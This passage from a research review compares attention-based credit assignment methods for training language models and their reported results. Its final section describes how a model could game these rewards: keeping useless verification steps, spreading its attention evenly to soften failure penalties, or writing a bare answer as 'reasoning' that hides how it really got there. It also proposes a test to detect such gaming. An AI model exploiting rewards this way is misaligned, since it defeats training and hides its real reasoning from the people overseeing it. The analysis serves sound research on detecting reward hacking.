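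| FlowTracer | Random and uncertain tokens | Other layers | Blocked attention, with random tokens as a control |
| AttnSR | Credit by position | None | None |
| AtManRL | Correctness only | None | Built into the reward |

*AttnSR* (2026) trains agents for long tasks and describes attention as a heuristic, not as evidence of causal contribution. On 274 simulated household tasks, its method raised the success rate from 91.2% to 97.1%. A rule that gave later steps more credit reached 92.3%, so position seems to explain little of the gain. However, the rule also lacked the confidence adjustment used in the attention version, and each result comes from one training run. Using an AI judge to score each turn worked almost as well as using attention, reaching 96.7%.

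None of these studies used random heads or compared training on attention with training on measured causal effects. The nearest comparison is with gradient-based credit, since gradients roughly estimate a token's effect. With Qwen3-8B, Li and colleagues got 40.0% from gradients and 43.2% from their coupled method. Either the gradients were a poor estimate, or a token's usefulness for training differs from its effect on the answer. Li and colleagues found that their global heads often highlight the same tokens as the receiver heads in *Thought Anchors*, but the receiver heads' attention was only weakly correlated with the effect of resampling a sentence.

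The evidence so far is consistent with attention being a useful heuristic for assigning credit. FlowTracer's blocking test also shows that high-flow tokens tend to affect the answer, but because it tests large groups of tokens, it can't confirm the score of any one step.

### How a model might game the signal

Pruthi's deceptive models changed their attention because the training loss penalised it directly. The credit methods are less exposed to this because Li and colleagues and *AttnSR* both treat the attention scores as fixed numbers when updating the model, so the update can't raise a score directly. But training can still favour text that happens to score well.

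With *ATTNPO*, a needless check that restates the result may avoid the length penalty because the final solution attends to it. Training could then keep such checks while removing others that are equally useless. Nie and colleagues found that heads kept much the same ability to rank reasoning steps after 1,000 training steps (correlations of 0.88 and 0.89 in the two models). But they trained the models with only the length reward, without the attention-based credit that might change the heads' behaviour.

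The risk is greater when attention changes the total reward. *AttnSR* adds up to 0.25 × C × (R − R̄) across the earlier steps, where R̄ is a running average of past rewards and C is higher when attention is concentrated on a few of those steps. If the average is 0.8, this can add 0.05 to the reward for a success and subtract 0.20 for a failure. An agent could reduce the penalty for failing by spreading its attention evenly, although a success would still always receive a higher reward than a failure.

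The AtManRL reward has a different weakness. A model could work out the answer internally, write only "23" as its reasoning, and copy that number into its answer. The answer would depend heavily on the written reasoning, but the reasoning wouldn't show how the model reached 23. The models in the experiment still wrote about 100 tokens, so they hadn't reduced their reasoning to the answer alone. Höth and colleagues are also concerned that the reward may discourage self-correction, such as "Wait, let me rethink".

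A test for reward gaming has to measure something the reward doesn't. For the jewel problem, a researcher could change "25" to "35" in the reasoning, remove everything after it and let the model continue. If the model still answers 23 without correcting the error, it probably isn't using the written step, however much attention that step receives.
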